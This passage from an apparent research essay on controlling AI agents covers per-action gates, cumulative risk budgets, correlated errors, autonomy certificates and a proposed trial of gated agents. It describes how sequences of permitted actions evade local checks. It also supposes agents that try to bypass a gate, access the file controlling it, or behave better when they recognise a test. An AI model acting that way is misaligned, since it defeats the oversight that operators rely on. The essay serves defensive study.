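Reading a customer database and sending an email outside the company are each usually harmless, but an agent that does the first and then the second may leak the customers' data. Kaptein and colleagues explain that ordinary access permissions can't catch this because they don't depend on what the agent did earlier.

De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues prove the general point with an example from lending. Two groups of applicants are equally creditworthy, but one has shorter credit histories, so its scores are less certain. Each lending program deducts points for uncertainty and treats applicants with equal scores equally. Every program passes its own fairness check, yet together they approve fewer people from the group with short histories. In a simulation of 200 such programs, the gap in approval rates grew from 5 to 41 percentage points, about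 eight times the chosen limit, even though every program passed its check.

When a monitor tracked the overall gap and reduced the programs' authority, the gap stayed at 5.2 points. But the monitor had perfect information and the programs followed fixed formulas, so the simulation doesn't show how well this would work with AI agents. The proof shows that local checks can fail to limit the overall gap, but it doesn't show that they usually fail.

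A gate that limits the cost of each action doesn't cap the total cost unless it also limits the number of actions. Suppose a freight agent may reroute any lorry if the change costs less than £500, and it sends 40 lorries to a port that can unload only ten that day. Each decision is within the limit, but the total cost could approach £20,000, and 30 lorries would be stuck.

Splitting work into tiny steps can make this worse. Each decision becomes easy to audit, but a model that is shown one lorry at a time, as GPT-4.1-mini was shown one move at a time, cannot detect the combined effect, such as a queue at the port.

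### Fifty steps with a 1% error rate

Even a good gate lets some harmful actions through, and the risk grows with the length of the task. If each of 50 steps has an independent 1% chance of a harmful approval, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 39.5%

If an agent has a 1% chance of failing at each step, its chance of failing at least once in 100 steps is 63%. Its half-life, the number of steps at which its chance of success falls to 50%, is 69 steps. Ord (2025) proposed the same pattern for how often agents fail at tasks in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* If the failure rate is constant, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one task has a 25% chance of completing a task twice as long.

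Ord based this on tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, but has since concluded that the failure rate probably falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the success curve behind this conclusion doesn't prove it. A mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, can produce the same curve, because the long tasks that agents complete are mostly easy ones.

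Tasks do seem to differ in this way. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian of METR's repeated runs, in which an agent attempted the same task several times. All the attempts had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if they were independent. Most failed tasks harm nobody, but harmful approvals may well cluster in the same way. The table shows how much clustering could matter when the average, the same in every row, is half a harmful approval per 50-step task.

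| How the errors arise | Tasks with at least one harmful approval | Average number in those tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, with a 1% chance at every step | 39.5% | 1.3 |
| One task in ten is hard (9.1% a step) and the rest are easy (0.1%) | 14.3% | 3.5 |
| All 50 steps go wrong together in 1% of tasks | 1% | 50 |

Shared causes therefore make harmful tasks rarer but worse. They also weaken any second check. If errors are independent and a second model catches 90% of them, the 39.5% falls to 4.9%. In the middle row, if the second model catches every error on easy tasks but misses the same errors as the first on hard ones, the 14.3% falls only to 9.9%.

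The voting in the puzzle experiment worked because the errors were mostly unrelated. In a sample of 10,000 steps, two runs never got the same step wrong. Even so, one step of the full puzzle took 18 rounds of voting, for no obvious reason.

Long tasks may also raise the error rate per step. Zhao ran four experiments with two openly available models, asking for either a certain number of steps or twice as many, and compared accuracy on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. Accuracy was lower in the longer version in all four, and the longer lists in the prompt seemed to explain much of the difference. If a company measures an error rate of 1% per step on short tasks and the rate doubles on long ones, the chance of at least one error over 50 independent steps is 64%.

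### Limits on the total

A company can limit the risk of a whole task by estimating each action's chance of causing harm, adding these up, and having the agent stop for review when the sum reaches, say, 10%. The chance of at least one harmful action can't exceed this sum, however the errors are related. At 1% per action, the agent would stop after every ten actions, so a 50-step task would need four reviews along the way.

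The budget depends on accurate estimates of risk. If the company believes the risk is 0.1% per action when it is 1%, the agent can take 100 actions before it stops, and the chance of harm is 63% if errors are independent. Kaptein and colleagues say that Kyvvu's scores indicate how serious a concern is, but that nobody has yet calibrated them against actual violations.

Their proposed company-wide budget also has a gap because it counts only the score at a task's last step. Under their example rule for data leaving the company, an agent that emailed out a sensitive file at step 20 and formatted a spreadsheet at step 50 would finish with a score of zero. Adding up the scores from every step would fix this.

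Budgets for money, customer records or lorries per port are easier to set because they don't require anyone to estimate risk. But someone has to foresee which totals will matter, and a fixed total will also block legitimate work on unusually busy days.

A person could also review the whole plan before the agent starts, and might notice that steps 3 and 17 together would leak data. Reviewing a plan might take 20 minutes, while reviewing 50 actions at two minutes each would take 100. However, agents change their plans as they go. If each step has a 5% chance of forcing a change, only about 8% of 50-step plans will go unchanged, and the average plan will be revised 2.5 times. If each revision takes another 20 minutes to review, the total rises to 70 minutes, and the reviewer may only skim the third version.

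Making actions reversible gives people time to catch mistakes. A company could hold outgoing emails for an hour and payments until the evening. If staff noticed and undid 80% of harmful actions in time, the 39.5% would fall to 9.5%. Holding them would also delay every harmless email and payment, and it can't help once an outsider has read the data.

### Widening a boundary that works

Once a boundary works, companies have a commercial reason to widen it. Amigud's stated goal is a "fully autonomous supply chain", and Infios sells the software. Its customers also save money on staff time when fewer cases are escalated. Their accounts show that staff time every month but don't show the losses that a boundary prevents.

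Amigud's last stage differs in kind from the earlier ones. With the 48-hour rule, the user picks a number and the software must apply it. In the last stage, the software decides how much each delay matters. Amigud says the user still sets guardrails, but this limit now depends on the judgement of the system it is supposed to restrict.

A good record is evidence only about the kinds of decisions it includes. Even if a random audit finds no errors in a system's decisions on delays under 48 hours, that is little evidence that the system would handle five-day delays well, because those may involve spoiled food or a broken contract.

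Suppose a company doubles its agent's spending limit after every quarter without a visible incident. A £500 limit would reach £128,000 after two years without one. If the chance of a visible incident is 5% a quarter, about two-thirds of companies with this policy would get that far. As the limit rose, reviewers would see less of the agent's work. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) argues that, in general, greater autonomy always means weaker or less frequent oversight. Each increase therefore makes it harder to discover that the previous one was a mistake.

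Feng and colleagues suggest certificates that state the highest level of autonomy an agent may have. A third party would run its own tests before issuing one, and the certificate would become invalid if the agent's model, tools or surroundings changed. A clean record in booking lorries would not then justify giving an agent the new power to pay carriers. Frequent retesting would be expensive, so they would allow a faster procedure for minor updates, but this would give developers a reason to classify larger updates as minor.

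De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues write that "no agent earns authority automatically". For each increase in authority, they would require a person's approval, evidence from stress tests, a way to reverse the change and a time limit. The time limit is especially useful against commercial pressure, because the wider authority lapses if nobody renews it.

An agent's authority can also grow without any formal decision, for example when staff stop reading what they approve. Trumpler and colleagues criticise fixed levels of autonomy for missing gradual changes and propose a continuous score for each task, based partly on how much the agent consults its user. A falling rate of consultation could warn managers that the agent's authority had grown, though it might also mean that the agent had improved.

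### A test of transfer

A test of whether these lessons carry over has to compare gated agents with agents that have broad permissions, which the 25-task experiment in the previous section did not do. Such a test could use a working copy of a freight company's systems, cut off from the real ones. The agents would rebook delayed shipments, pay carriers and answer customs queries in tasks of about 5, 20 and 50 steps. Some tasks would be routine. Others would give the agent an incentive to take a forbidden action, to take a series of permitted actions that together cause harm, or to access a file that controls the gate. People who had no part in building the gate should write the tasks and keep them secret from those who did.

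Researchers would assign the tasks at random to three groups of agents, all using the same model. The first group would have broad permissions and an instruction to ask before doing anything risky. The second would have a gate that checks each action separately, and the third would have the same gate plus limits on totals and checks on sequences of actions. Every group should get the same number of reviewer hours, or extra human work might explain the result. The reviewers would help only when an agent or its gate asked, and would log what they did, much as in the "assisted evaluation" that Feng and colleagues propose.

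The main outcome would be the share of tasks in which harm occurred, judged from the state of the systems afterwards rather than the agent's account. Researchers would also record the size of the losses, the share of tasks completed correctly, needless escalations and attempts to bypass the gate. Some of the 50-step tasks should begin with the same steps as shorter ones, as in Zhao's experiments, to show whether length raises the error rate.

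If agents with broad permissions caused harm in 10% of long tasks and the gate halved that rate, researchers would need about 430 long tasks per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The tasks in each group should all be different, because repeated attempts at the same task tend to end the same way.

The researchers should set the pass mark in advance. For example, they could require the gate to halve the share of 50-step tasks that end in harm, while agents still complete at least 90% as many tasks as the group with broad permissions. The claim that the lessons transfer would fail if harm were just as common with the gate, if the gate helped in short tasks but not in long ones, or if it reduced harm only because agents completed less work. If only the third group passed, checking actions one at a time would not be enough, and designers should make the gate keep a running total,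 as the vaccine label does.

Agents might recognise such a test and behave better during it. A second trial could therefore randomly assign real, low-value shipments to the different kinds of control. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues, who work for the bank Santander, warn that an institution testing its own controls has an incentive to find that they work. They recommend registering the hypotheses beforehand, giving regulators access to the raw records, and involving outside academics who are free to publish whatever the result.
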